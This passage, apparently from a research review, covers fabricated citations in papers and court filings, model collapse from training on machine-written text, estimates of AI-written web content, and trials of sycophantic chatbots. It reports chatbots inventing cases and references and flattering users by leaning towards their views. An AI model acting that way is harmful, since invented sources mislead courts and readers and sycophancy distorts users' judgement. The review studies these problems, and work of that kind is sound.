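An author who copies such an entry may never have used a language model. Sakai and colleagues therefore oppose automatic penalties for a single fake reference, though they point out that the author can't have opened the source. The entries also make the usual check, searching for the title, less reliable. The final step of Zhao and colleagues' method depends on Google Scholar, so the method will miss more fake references as these entries accumulate. Because developers train models on open-access papers, the fake references can also end up in training text.

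### Fake cases in court

Lawyers face the same problem with court decisions, which they cite to show that the law supports their client. The first prominent example was Mata v. Avianca, a personal injury claim against an airline in New York. The plaintiff's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and filed a brief citing at least six decisions that didn't exist, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*. When the court asked about them, the lawyers stood by the cases and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty and made them write to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He found that they had acted in bad faith, partly because they made misleading statements after the problem came up.

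Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, began collecting such cases in April 2025. Willison (2025) counted 116 in Charlotin's database that May, and Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 in December. The total reached 2,184 on 10 October 2026, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, put it at 2,334 by 23 November.

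Charlotin lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-generated falsehoods, usually fake citations. He also includes a few in which AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. He leaves out fakes that no court discussed, and an entry doesn't necessarily mean that anyone was punished. Of the 1,492 US cases in October, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. By Vaquill's count, 116 of the lawyers' cases led to a professional sanction, and the median financial penalty or award of costs was $3,000.

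The total doesn't give a rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. The quarterly number of cases has fallen during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better models. That is plausible, but the latest figures may rise as he finds more decisions, and courts often rule months after a filing.

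Penalties have become harsher in some courts. In June 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended two immigration lawyers from practising before it for six months. They had admitted not checking citations supplied by unlicensed brief writers, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Suspends 2 Attys For 6 Months Over AI Hallucinations*. A federal judge in Mississippi found AI errors in briefs from both sides of a dispute over legal fees and removed all four lawyers from the case, according to Law360's *All Attys In Miss. Suit DQd For Back-To-Back-To-Back AI Flubs*.

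### A judge's order with invented plaintiffs

In Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch, the judge's own order contained invented material. The case challenges a Mississippi law that restricts diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and colleges. On 20 July 2025, US District Judge Henry Wingate issued a temporary order blocking the law. Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*, reports that the order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, attributed to the law four phrases that aren't in it, and cited declarations from four people who appear nowhere in the court record.

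The state's lawyers pointed out errors two days later. Wingate replaced the order with a corrected version under the original date, and later called the inaccuracies "clerical". The corrected version still cited an appeals court decision that doesn't exist. The news outlet Mississippi Today questioned that citation the same month. After a US senator asked about AI, Wingate said that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, while drafting, and that an early draft had reached the public record without the usual review.

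Wingate later issued a preliminary injunction that continued to block the law, and the state appealed. At the hearing, one of the appeal judges asked whether the court could be confident that the made-up citations hadn't swayed Wingate's decision, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*. That is hard for outsiders to establish. A judge might have reached the same result without the fake case, but a written decision is supposed to show the parties the actual reasons.

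On 22 October 2026, the Fifth Circuit cancelled the injunction and ordered that a different judge take over. It didn't sanction Wingate or decide whether the law is constitutional. The fabrications were only part of the reason, since the main opinion also criticised Wingate's reading of Supreme Court precedents. Arrington (2026) reports in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* that the state can enforce the law again in the meantime. The teachers, students and others who brought the case therefore lost their protection partly because of errors they had no part in.

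### Which checks work

Invented references are easier to detect in science and law because references there have a standard form and large public indexes list the real ones. In court, the opposing lawyers also have a strong reason to look up each citation, and the judge often explains in public what went wrong. A made-up figure in a company memo can't be checked against such an index, and there may be no opponent to challenge it. Zhao and colleagues conclude that invention is probably more common in documents such as government reports and clinical notes, which seems likely, though they didn't measure it.

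Automatic checking is less reliable than it sounds, even where indexes exist. Badalova and Mayr tested five free tools on 104 references from three documents. They had verified by hand that 71 were sound and 33 were fake or had serious errors.

| Tool | Bad references caught (of 33) | Good references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
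| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker missed only one bad reference but flagged half of the good ones. If references were invented at the rate found on arXiv, about 39 in 10,000 would be fake. At the same error rates, RefChecker would catch 38 of them and also flag about 5,000 real references. The test was small, and HalRef is designed for papers in one format, so the exact numbers may not apply elsewhere. But when fakes are this rare, even a much better tool would flag mostly real references.

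This makes the tools more useful to authors than to editors. An author, who should have the cited paper at hand, can settle a false alarm in a minute, but a conference with thousands of submissions can't check every flag. Organisers can look first at papers with several flagged references. In Sakai and colleagues' audit, 5% of the papers with one flagged reference contained a fake, compared with 77% of those with four or more.

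The nonprofit Free Law Project offers a free service that checks US legal citations against the more than 18 million in its collection. The service would probably have exposed the fake cases in Mata within minutes. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, which Nadia Hicks (2026) wrote for the project, explains which errors need other checks. A lawyer needs a citator, which tracks later rulings, to find out whether a court has overturned a real case, and has to read the case to find out whether it supports the argument.

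The output of specialised research tools still needs checking. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, who found that legal research systems using retrieval hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Some newer systems may do better.

Deleting a fake citation doesn't correct a document if the claims it supported remain. In Couvrette v. Wisnovsky, an Oregon case, lawyers removed the fake cases from a filing but kept the statements of law that those cases were supposed to support. A citation checker would have found nothing wrong with the new version, but the court called the change a cover-up. The case led to the largest penalty against US lawyers in Charlotin's database, about $110,000.

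## Training models on machine-written text

The text that developers train models on can include millions of machine-written web pages with no obvious errors, as well as papers with invented references. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied what such text does to models over time by training a series of language models, each on text that the previous one had written.

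### A chain of small models

Researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million parameters, on a set of Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the 64 tokens that might follow each block, producing an artificial set as large as the real one. They trained the next model on the artificial set, had it write another, and repeated the process.

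Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. When the later models saw none of the original text, their perplexity on real articles rose from 20 to 28. The paper also gives 34 for the model tuned on real articles, with no explanation of the difference. OPT-125m scored 115 before any tuning, so the later models had still learned a good deal. When Shumailov and colleagues mixed 10% of the original text into each round of training, the models got only slightly worse.

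The first model also scored the text its successors wrote. The successors produced more and more text that the first model rated as highly likely, but also some that it would hardly ever have produced. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the first model stayed roughly on the subject, though it dated an 18th-century church to the late 19th century. The ninth generation's continuation of the same prompt listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

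Shumailov and colleagues call this process model collapse. Early on, a model loses the rare cases in the tails of the original distribution. Later, its output barely resembles the original and often varies far less.

Some of the narrowing may come from using beam search to generate the text. Beam search looks for highly probable continuations instead of picking tokens at random according to their probabilities, so it leaves out unusual text from the start. Simple repetition doesn't seem to be the cause, because penalising repeated phrases doubled the perplexity.

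### Why rare cases disappear first

Suppose heights in a population average 170 cm, with a standard deviation of 10 cm and therefore a variance of 100. A researcher measures 100 people, fits a bell curve, throws the measurements away, draws 100 made-up heights from the curve and fits a new curve to those. The maximum-likelihood method estimates the variance by averaging the squared distances from the sample's own mean. A sample lies a little closer to its own mean than to the true one, so the estimate is too small on average. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, give the factor for n measurements as (n − 1)/n, which is 0.99 here. If the researcher repeats the process t times,

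expected variance = original variance × (1 − 1/n)^t

After 100 generations, the expected variance is 37% of the original, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6 cm. Even if the mean stayed at 170 cm, the share of people taller than 190 cm would fall from about 1 in 44 to about 1 in 2,000. The mean also drifts because every sample is slightly off, and it typically ends up about 8 cm from where it started.

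Dividing by 99 instead of 100 removes the bias, and Shumailov and colleagues' theorem uses this version. The expected variance then stays at 100, but in almost every run the actual variance eventually shrinks to nothing. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but a 50% rise followed by a 50% fall leaves only 75% of the original. The variance therefore shrinks in most runs, while a few runs with very large variance keep the average up. After 100 generations, the median run has about 36% of its original variance with this method and about 13% with maximum likelihood.

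*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) and *Context Collapse* (2026) argue that researchers should study individual training runs, because a developer trains one expensive model at a time and can't average over thousands of attempts.

Larger samples slow the narrowing. With a million measurements, the expected variance would fall by only about 0.01% over 100 generations. But a larger sample doesn't protect a fact that appears in only one document. If one of M documents contains a fact, and the next generation draws M documents at the same frequencies, the chance that none contains it is (1 − 1/M)^M, or about 37% whether M is a thousand or a billion. A fact in ten documents has less than a 0.01% chance of vanishing in one generation. Once a fact is lost, later models in the chain can recover it only by chance.

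### Keeping the old data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, object that machine-written text joins the older human text on the internet and does not replace it. To compare replacing old text with adding to it, they trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. Each model then wrote as many new stories as there had been originally.

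When the new stories replaced the old ones, each generation of models predicted the original stories less well. By the eighth generation, one model was writing phrases like "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant". When the new stories were added to the old ones, later models did as well as the first or better. Adding stories also gives later models more text, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues tried replacing the old stories with increasingly large sets of new ones. The models still got worse, though more slowly. Generating text with less randomness made the models worse faster, which supports the suspicion that beam search contributed to the narrowing in Shumailov and colleagues' experiment.

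A regression model explains the difference. Each generation fits a line to data points, then creates new points by adding random noise to the line's predictions. If the new points replace the old ones, each fit adds its own error to the earlier errors, so after n generations the expected squared error is n times the first generation's.

Under accumulation, the second fit uses the original points and an equal number of new ones. The original points favour the first line, while the new points favour the first line plus a fresh error. The second line is halfway between, so it takes on half of the fresh error, which is a quarter once squared. The third generation adds a ninth, and the total is

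error after n generations ÷ first error = 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645.

| Generations | Replacement | Replacement with ever larger synthetic sets | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |
| Limit | None | None | 1.645 |

Gerstgrasser and colleagues conclude that accumulation avoids collapse, by which they mean that the error stays bounded. This is a fairly modest achievement, since by the tenth generation the developer has ten times as much data as in the first and 55% more error, whereas ten times as much real data would have cut the error to about a tenth. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) also notes that accumulation produces a worse model than training on real data alone, and proposes weighting real and synthetic data differently.

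In an experiment with pictures of faces, the error still rose slowly even with accumulation, and the generated faces kept major differences such as gender but lost smaller ones such as glasses.

*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the result beyond this regression model, provided that developers keep the original data and everything generated since. The original data matter most, because a developer who still has them can train a new model on them after a collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes recovery from collapse as nearly impossible, which is true when a chain of models has only its own output to learn from.

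### When more data stops helping

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reach a gloomier conclusion. They study a single round of training on a mixture of real and synthetic data, in which the synthetic data come from a source that is wrong in a consistent way. In the simplest version of their regression model, with plenty of data,

error ≈ σ²d/n + p²c²

Here n is the number of training examples, d is the number of quantities the model has to learn, σ² is the noise in the data, p is the share of examples that are synthetic, and c² measures how far the synthetic source is from the truth. More data shrinks the first term but not the second, because if a tenth of the examples follow the wrong line, the fitted line ends up a tenth of the way from the true line to the wrong one, however many examples there are.

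The paper claims that even 1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. The formula supports this, but the effect is small because the synthetic share is squared. Suppose σ² and c² are both 1. With 10% synthetic data, the error can't fall below 0.01, and the formula's first term shrinks to that level at 100 examples for each quantity to be learned. With 1% synthetic data, the floor is 0.0001, and the first term reaches it at 10,000 examples per quantity.

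This doesn't contradict Gerstgrasser and colleagues, whose models make random errors that partly average out. The synthetic source in *Strong Model Collapse* is more like one that repeats the same misconception every time. If a synthetic source is accurate, c is zero and the penalty disappears, so the result depends on the quality of the text, not on who or what wrote it.

Dohmatob and colleagues also trained small language models on mixtures of stories. Even moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed the improvement that came with more data. They expect the improvement to stop eventually, but the experiment showed only the slowing. In both groups' language experiments, other models had written the stories that the researchers treated as real. The results therefore show what happens when a small model imitates a larger one, which may differ from what happens when a model imitates people.

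### How much human data is enough

Much of the theory assumes that developers can tell real data from synthetic data or know how much of each they have. Turgeman and Tirer do not assume that developers can separate the two. In their version of the bell-curve experiment, each new batch mixes real samples with samples from the current fitted curve, and the next fit uses all the samples collected so far, without labels showing which are real.

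They prove that the fitted curve converges to the true one whenever real samples make up a fixed share of each batch, however small. The share can even fall towards zero if it falls slowly enough. The exact condition depends on the new real samples added in each round, measured as a fraction of the whole pool. The fit converges if the sum of these fractions over all rounds grows without limit, and fails to converge if it doesn't. With batches of equal size, a real share that shrinks like 1/ln t after t rounds is enough, but one that shrinks like 1/√t isn't.

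Convergence can be extremely slow, though. For the estimate of the mean, the speed depends on whether synthetic samples make up more than half of each batch.

| Synthetic share of new data | Increase in total data needed to halve the squared error |
|---|---|
| Less than 50% | 2 times |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 90% | 32 times |
| 99% | About a million billion times |

In one calculation, a pool of a million samples, 90% of them synthetic, gave an estimate of the mean only about as accurate as one from 100 real samples. The pool contained about 100,000 real samples, so anyone able to pick them out would have had a far better estimate. Turgeman and Tirer saw a broadly similar pattern when they repeatedly trained an image generator on a mix of real and synthetic data, except that the generator eventually stopped improving when the synthetic share was high.

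Other results depend on different assumptions. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) finds that models trained only on their own output always collapse, and that those trained on a mix of human and synthetic data stay close to the original only if developers limit the synthetic share. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) shows that training settles into a stable region if the ratio of human to synthetic data exceeds a threshold. This is weaker than converging to the truth, because the model may keep some error permanently.

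*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that learn from one another. A model can avoid collapse even if it trains only on another model's output, as long as the other model gets its information from stable sources. The origin of machine-written text may therefore be a better guide to the risk of collapse than its proportion in the training data. For example, summaries of a human-written encyclopedia may all be synthetic, but their information still comes from a human source.

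None of this establishes what percentage of machine-written text is safe for training language models. Two numbers describe everything there is to learn in the bell-curve model, but human writing contains a vast range of separate facts, many of them rare.

### Eight definitions of collapse

Researchers also disagree about what counts as collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. Three define collapse as a rise in a model's error on real data, whether a catastrophic rise, any rise at all, or a rise without limit. Four define it as a change in the model's output, which may lose nearly all variety, lose or blend major categories, lose rare cases, or include things that don't occur in real data. The last defines it as a change in how quickly the error falls as the training set grows.

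Collapse has so many definitions that two groups can draw opposite conclusions from the same graph. In an experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Alemohammad's group called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the levelling off as evidence that accumulating data prevents collapse.

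The definitions can also shift within a paper. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the fitted bell curve moves arbitrarily far from the original and that its variance shrinks to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the distance grows without limit because the mean wanders, not because the variance shrinks.

They also argue that the language-model results in an earlier version of the paper don't show a loss of rare cases, because perplexity levelled off and the main sign of trouble was strange new text. This seems too dismissive, because successive models produced more and more text to which the first model assigned a high probability, as one would expect if unusual text were disappearing.

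Schaeffer and colleagues estimate how long a complete collapse would take, using a simple model in which each generation resamples the same number of items from the one before. The expected number of generations until only one kind of item remains is proportional to the number of items multiplied by their entropy, a measure of variety. They estimate that with roughly a quadrillion tokens of text available, people could train trillions of models before noticing the start of total collapse. This makes total collapse seem remote, but in the same model a fact that appears once has a 37% chance of vanishing in the first generation.

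Schaeffer and colleagues take this into account in their forecast. They expect models to lose some rare cases and categories, though they don't say how many or how fast. They don't expect a catastrophic rise in error, because developers keep old data and improve their filters. Two of them, Schaeffer and Koyejo, also worked on the accumulation paper, so they are not neutral judges of the dispute, but their forecast fits the evidence from both sides.

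### Synthetic data on purpose

Developers also generate training text deliberately. Often they have a small model rewrite existing web pages, for example as clear encyclopedic prose or as questions and answers. According to *BeyondWeb* (2025), organisations have used substantial computing power to build ever larger collections of such text. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) presents FinePhrase, a collection of 486 billion tokens. Its creators mix it with original web text to guard against collapse.

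Rewriting differs from the recursive training tested in the experiments because the information still comes from the source page. A model that rewrites a page about a village church may introduce errors, but it doesn't have to rely on what it learned about the church in training. If developers start from a broad range of pages, the rewritten collection can keep much of that range.

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) compared rewritten pages with textbook-style chapters that a model wrote from outlines or keywords. They trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters and tested how well each predicted human-written text.

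| Training text | Result compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| Rewritten pages only | No faster |
| One-third rewritten pages, two-thirds web text | Same performance with 5 to 10 times less training, given a large data budget |
| Textbook chapters only | Notably worse |
| Two-thirds textbook chapters, one-third web text | Worse |
| One-third textbook chapters, two-thirds web text | Better after about 20 billion tokens |

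Kang and colleagues found no sign of collapse from rewritten pages, but the textbook mixtures showed patterns that collapse theory predicts. The difference makes sense, because the textbook chapters relied much more on what the generating model already knew. The web text in the comparison was unfiltered, so part of the benefit of rewriting may have come from cleaning up messy pages, and filtering might have provided some of that benefit too. The study covers only one round of training, so it can't show what happens when the next model rewrites text that an earlier model has rewritten.

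The evidence on model size is mixed. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) tested models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Performance stayed within 3% of the baseline with up to 20% synthetic data, and larger models tolerated about twice the proportion that smaller ones did. Kang and colleagues found that larger models benefited slightly less from a high synthetic share, and Dohmatob and colleagues found that they could be harmed more. The three groups used different kinds of synthetic text, so there may be no general answer.

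### Checking the text before training

Filtering can improve a new model as well as limit the damage. Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of mathematics problems, and a checker accepts 95% of the correct solutions and 5% of the wrong ones. About 97% of the accepted solutions will be correct, so a new model could learn from better answers than the old one usually gave. This is possible because the checker adds information about which answers are right. Without it, the new model would also learn from the 40% of solutions that are wrong.

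Even a checker that makes no mistakes can narrow the training data. If a model attempts equal numbers of familiar and unusual problems, and solves 90% of the familiar ones but only 10% of the unusual ones, the checker will accept nine solutions to familiar problems for every one to an unusual problem. Developers can compensate by generating more attempts at the unusual problems, but only if they notice the imbalance.

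There are few good ways to check obscure facts. Software can test a proof or a program, but it cannot work out Adam Kalai's birthday without a reliable record, and developers who have that record can train on it directly. A second model used as a checker may catch random errors, but it will miss a misconception that both models learned.

### How much of the web is machine-written

The Common Crawl archive, which developers often use for training, gives a rough picture of how much machine-written text a crawler would find. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 of its snapshots between 2019 and August 2026. They estimate that 24% of pages in the latest snapshot contained text that AI had generated or edited, with a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. The share was 33% among English-only pages and 17% among pages with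 no English. Since early 2025, the overall share has grown by about 8 percentage points a year.

Machine-written text is more common on obscure sites. Its estimated share was 27.5% on the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses and local organisations, and 11.6% on the most central ones. It was about 6% on .edu and .gov pages and nearly 30% on .com pages. A developer who favours well-connected sites would therefore collect less machine-written text than the average suggests, but might miss human writing on subjects that only small sites cover.

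These estimates depend heavily on corrections for detection errors. On pages from before 2022, when almost none of the text could have been machine-written, the main detector flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that combined English with another language. A stronger commercial detector, run on a sample of these old pages, flagged none of the ones the main detector had flagged, which suggests that those were false alarms. In tests, the main detector also missed about 28% of fully machine-written English text and about 64% of machine-written text in other languages.

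Visokay and colleagues use these error rates to adjust their estimates. The non-English figure is the least reliable, because the test texts came from 2023-era models and did not cover several major languages, including French, Spanish and Japanese. If the detector catches more of today's machine-written text than it did in those tests, 17% is too high.

The errors also show a risk of cleaning training data automatically. Deleting every page this detector flagged would have removed more than a quarter of the bilingual pages that people wrote before ChatGPT existed. Filtering meant to keep models from losing unusual human writing could remove some of that writing from the training data.

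A simpler count by the Pew Research Center, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), found signs of AI authorship in only 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. It used a version of the same detector but didn't correct for the detector's errors. If the detector caught 72% of machine-written pages and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, the corrected figure would be about 13%, so the correction alone can't explain the gap between 10% and 33%. The two groups may have used different detector thresholds or selected pages differently. Visokay and colleagues, for example, leave out very short pages.

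Older pages lower the overall share of AI-written text. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI authorship in more than a third of pages published after ChatGPT's release. Pew Research Center's notes on the study cite a similar result from Dolezal and colleagues, who used the Internet Archive and found that 35% of newly published websites contained AI-generated or AI-assisted text. The share among new pages is more relevant to the theory of recursive training, which concerns how much of each new batch of data is AI-written. That share is below the 50% mark at which convergence slows in the bell-curve model, but the comparison is rough, because AI-edited pages may still contain plenty of human information and pages that look human may repeat a chatbot's claims. The counts also don't measure how much people have picked up chatbots' phrasing, or whether somebody planted a page to influence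 chatbots.

### What the progress of recent models shows

Language models have improved quickly while machine-written text has spread across the web. For example, the best net score on AA-Omniscience rose steeply in about a year, even though the test had become harder. This improvement is strong evidence against the prediction that machine-written text would soon make new models useless.

Continued improvement in models is weak evidence that machine-written text does no harm, because developers have also used more computing power, better filters and more reinforcement learning, any of which could hide a loss from poorer web text. To measure that loss, they would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with recent machine-written pages and one without. Few generations of models have trained on much machine-written web text, since its share of the web was close to zero until late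 2022.

An average score can also rise while rare knowledge disappears. A model that improves on 95 questions in 100 and forgets the answers to the other five will probably score higher overall. AA-Omniscience includes difficult questions in specialist fields, so its results are evidence against a broad loss of specialist knowledge. But its questions come from authoritative sources, and it doesn't test whether a model can still write in a minority dialect or describe a local custom that only a few people have written about.

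Researchers could test whether successive models get worse at rare subjects by measuring how well each one predicts human-written text on those subjects from before 2022. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) proposes a method that could give an earlier warning. It uses measurements from one generation to estimate the probability that a model's coverage of chosen rare cases will fall below a set level within a given number of generations. The method assumes fixed amounts of fresh real data and of text from the previous model, which developers can arrange in an experiment but can't easily guarantee when they collect text from the web.

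## Epistemic bubbles and the narrowing of shared knowledge

A chatbot's answer covers only a few of the points worth making about a subject. It may leave out different points for different users, so that people with different views get different information, or it may leave out much the same points for everyone.

### Missing voices and distrusted ones

In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes epistemic bubbles from echo chambers, two ways people come to hear only one side. An epistemic bubble leaves out relevant sources, often by accident. Nguyen gets much of his news from friends on Facebook, whom he chose because he likes them. If they were all well-informed professors of aesthetics, he might hear plenty about opera but nothing about rap or his country's slide into fascism. Such a network has poor coverage even though everyone in it is reliable.

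An echo chamber is a community whose members learn to distrust outsiders. Its core beliefs include reasons for dismissing anyone who disagrees. Nguyen's main example, taken from research by Jamieson and Cappella, is the radio host Rush Limbaugh. His constant attacks on the mainstream media gave his followers a reason to discount whatever it reported. Exposure to missing information can burst an epistemic bubble, but it may strengthen an echo chamber, because the members already have an explanation for it.

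A chatbot can easily create a bubble for one user by answering a leading question as asked, or by mentioning mainly the reasons that suit the user. An echo chamber would be harder to create because it requires a community, which one person and a program hardly form. The chatbot would also have to give the user reasons to distrust everyone else, which it might do by agreeing with a user who already thinks that journalists lie.

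*AI Pandering*, an audit of ChatGPT and Grok, found that both chatbots recommended different news sources to users with different politics. The chatbots also moved towards the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations. Suggesting sources sympathetic to a user's politics, without attacking other sources, builds an epistemic bubble rather than an echo chamber. The audit used language models to simulate users, so it can't show what real users come to believe.

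Bubbles also make people too confident. Nguyen borrows Wittgenstein's example of someone who looks through a stack of identical newspapers and treats each copy as further evidence for the headline. Similarly, if someone picks advisers because they favour the Paleo diet, the advisers' agreement is weak evidence for the diet. When a user states an opinion before consulting a sycophantic chatbot, the chatbot's agreement is weak evidence for much the same reason.

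### Asking a chatbot instead of a search engine

In *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024), Sharma, Liao and Xiao compared a search engine with chatbots that can search the web. They asked 115 Americans to research a disputed question, such as whether the US government should provide universal health care, and write a short essay. Some used a search page that listed articles, and others used a GPT-4 chatbot that summarised them. Both systems drew on the same 47 documents, of which 18 supported the proposal, 20 opposed it and 9 were neutral.

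In a second experiment, 148 more people used a chatbot that favoured or opposed the view they had stated beforehand. In the table, the lean of people's queries and essays is the percentage on their own side minus the percentage on the other. Opinion change is on a six-point scale, where positive numbers mean people moved further in their original direction. The last row compares how much people agreed, on a five-point scale, with two new articles, one from each side.

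| Measure | Search engine | Neutral chatbot | Agreeing chatbot | Opposing chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean of queries | 1.5% | 15.6% | 42.9% | 12.3% |
| Lean of essay | 35.4% | 34.8% | 51.7% | 15.6% |
| Opinion change | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Extra agreement with own side's article | 0.80 | 1.84 | 2.44 | 1.51 |

People asked the neutral chatbot more leading questions than they typed into the search engine, but their essays were no more one-sided and their opinions hardly changed. The queries also understate how one-sided the searches were, because search engine users could choose again when they clicked. They opened an average of 4.5 articles on their own side and 3.3 on the other, a lean of about 15%, close to that of the questions people asked the neutral chatbot. The clearest evidence against the neutral chatbot is in the last row, where its users favoured their own side's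 article much more strongly.

The agreeing chatbot had larger effects, but Sharma and colleagues reused the neutral group from the first experiment instead of randomly assigning new people to it. The difference in opinion change between the agreeing and neutral chatbots also fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. People noticed when the chatbot was biased against them, but those with the agreeing chatbot rated it as hardly more biased than the neutral one. This matters because people get out of an epistemic bubble only if they look for the information they are missing.

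### Trials of sycophantic chatbots

Training on human ratings can make a chatbot agree with users too readily, even when no one has instructed it to. Several larger trials have tested how this affects users.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (2026) describes the first, in which 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and their certainty about it before and after a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group used a chatbot instructed to validate the user's opinion, another used one instructed to question it, and a third used GPT-4o with neither instruction. A control group talked about cats and dogs. The later experiments used newer models and covered abortion, immigration and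 health care.

People became more extreme and more certain after talking to the validating chatbots, and less so after talking to the questioning ones. To find out why, Rathje and colleagues tested the effects of facts and flattery separately in the third experiment. One-sided facts did the most to make opinions more extreme, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. A polite, dry chatbot that presents facts selectively could therefore entrench a view more than a gushing one that offers no facts. Users again considered the agreeable chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased.

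These effects came from chatbots with special instructions. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) report in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that the standard models in Rathje and colleagues' work had no effect on political attitudes. Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment involved 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, such as how to invest or how much money to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and most then consulted a chatbot before making a final choice.

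The standard chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet it brought people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had no chatbot. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that it would drive the two sides apart. A second chatbot, instructed to be more sycophantic, brought the two sides together less, but didn't push them further apart than having no chatbot.

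Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and allow for it. If a friend praises every plan, enthusiasm means little and faint praise is a warning. In line with this, people who rarely used AI converged less, and people given more flattery than usual didn't discount all of it. The chatbot also supplied useful information, making people somewhat more accurate on tasks with a correct answer.

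The two sets of results are compatible, since people may defend a political identity more firmly than a choice of investments. The instructions also made a difference. The standard chatbots better represent ordinary use, and Conlon and Schwardmann found theirs about as sycophantic as the average of 102 other models.

Advice about personal conflicts gives more reason for concern. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, asked 800 people to talk to a chatbot about a real quarrel. People whose chatbot was sycophantic felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends than those whose chatbot was not. In a related experiment with imagined quarrels, telling people that the advice came from AI instead of a person made no significant difference. The study had no group without advice, so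 part of the gap may come from the non-sycophantic chatbot making people more conciliatory.

A chatbot can also supply what a bubble leaves out. In *Just the Facts* (2026), people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with an AI that argued against it. Their average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9 on a 100-point scale, compared with a fall of 1.4 points in a control group. A single written message worked nearly as well as a dialogue. These results are a little surprising on Nguyen's account, because many conspiracy theories come with reasons to distrust anyone who denies them. Perhaps believers haven't yet learned to distrust chatbots.

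### How well-chosen examples mislead a careful reasoner

People might resist flattery but still trust the evidence a chatbot gives them. Batista and Griffiths (2026) studied this with a classic puzzle in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. They told 557 people that the numbers 2-4-6 followed a hidden rule. The rule was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule and rated their confidence. Between rounds, a chatbot running GPT-5.1 gave them another example.

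| How the chatbot chose examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sequences that fit the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

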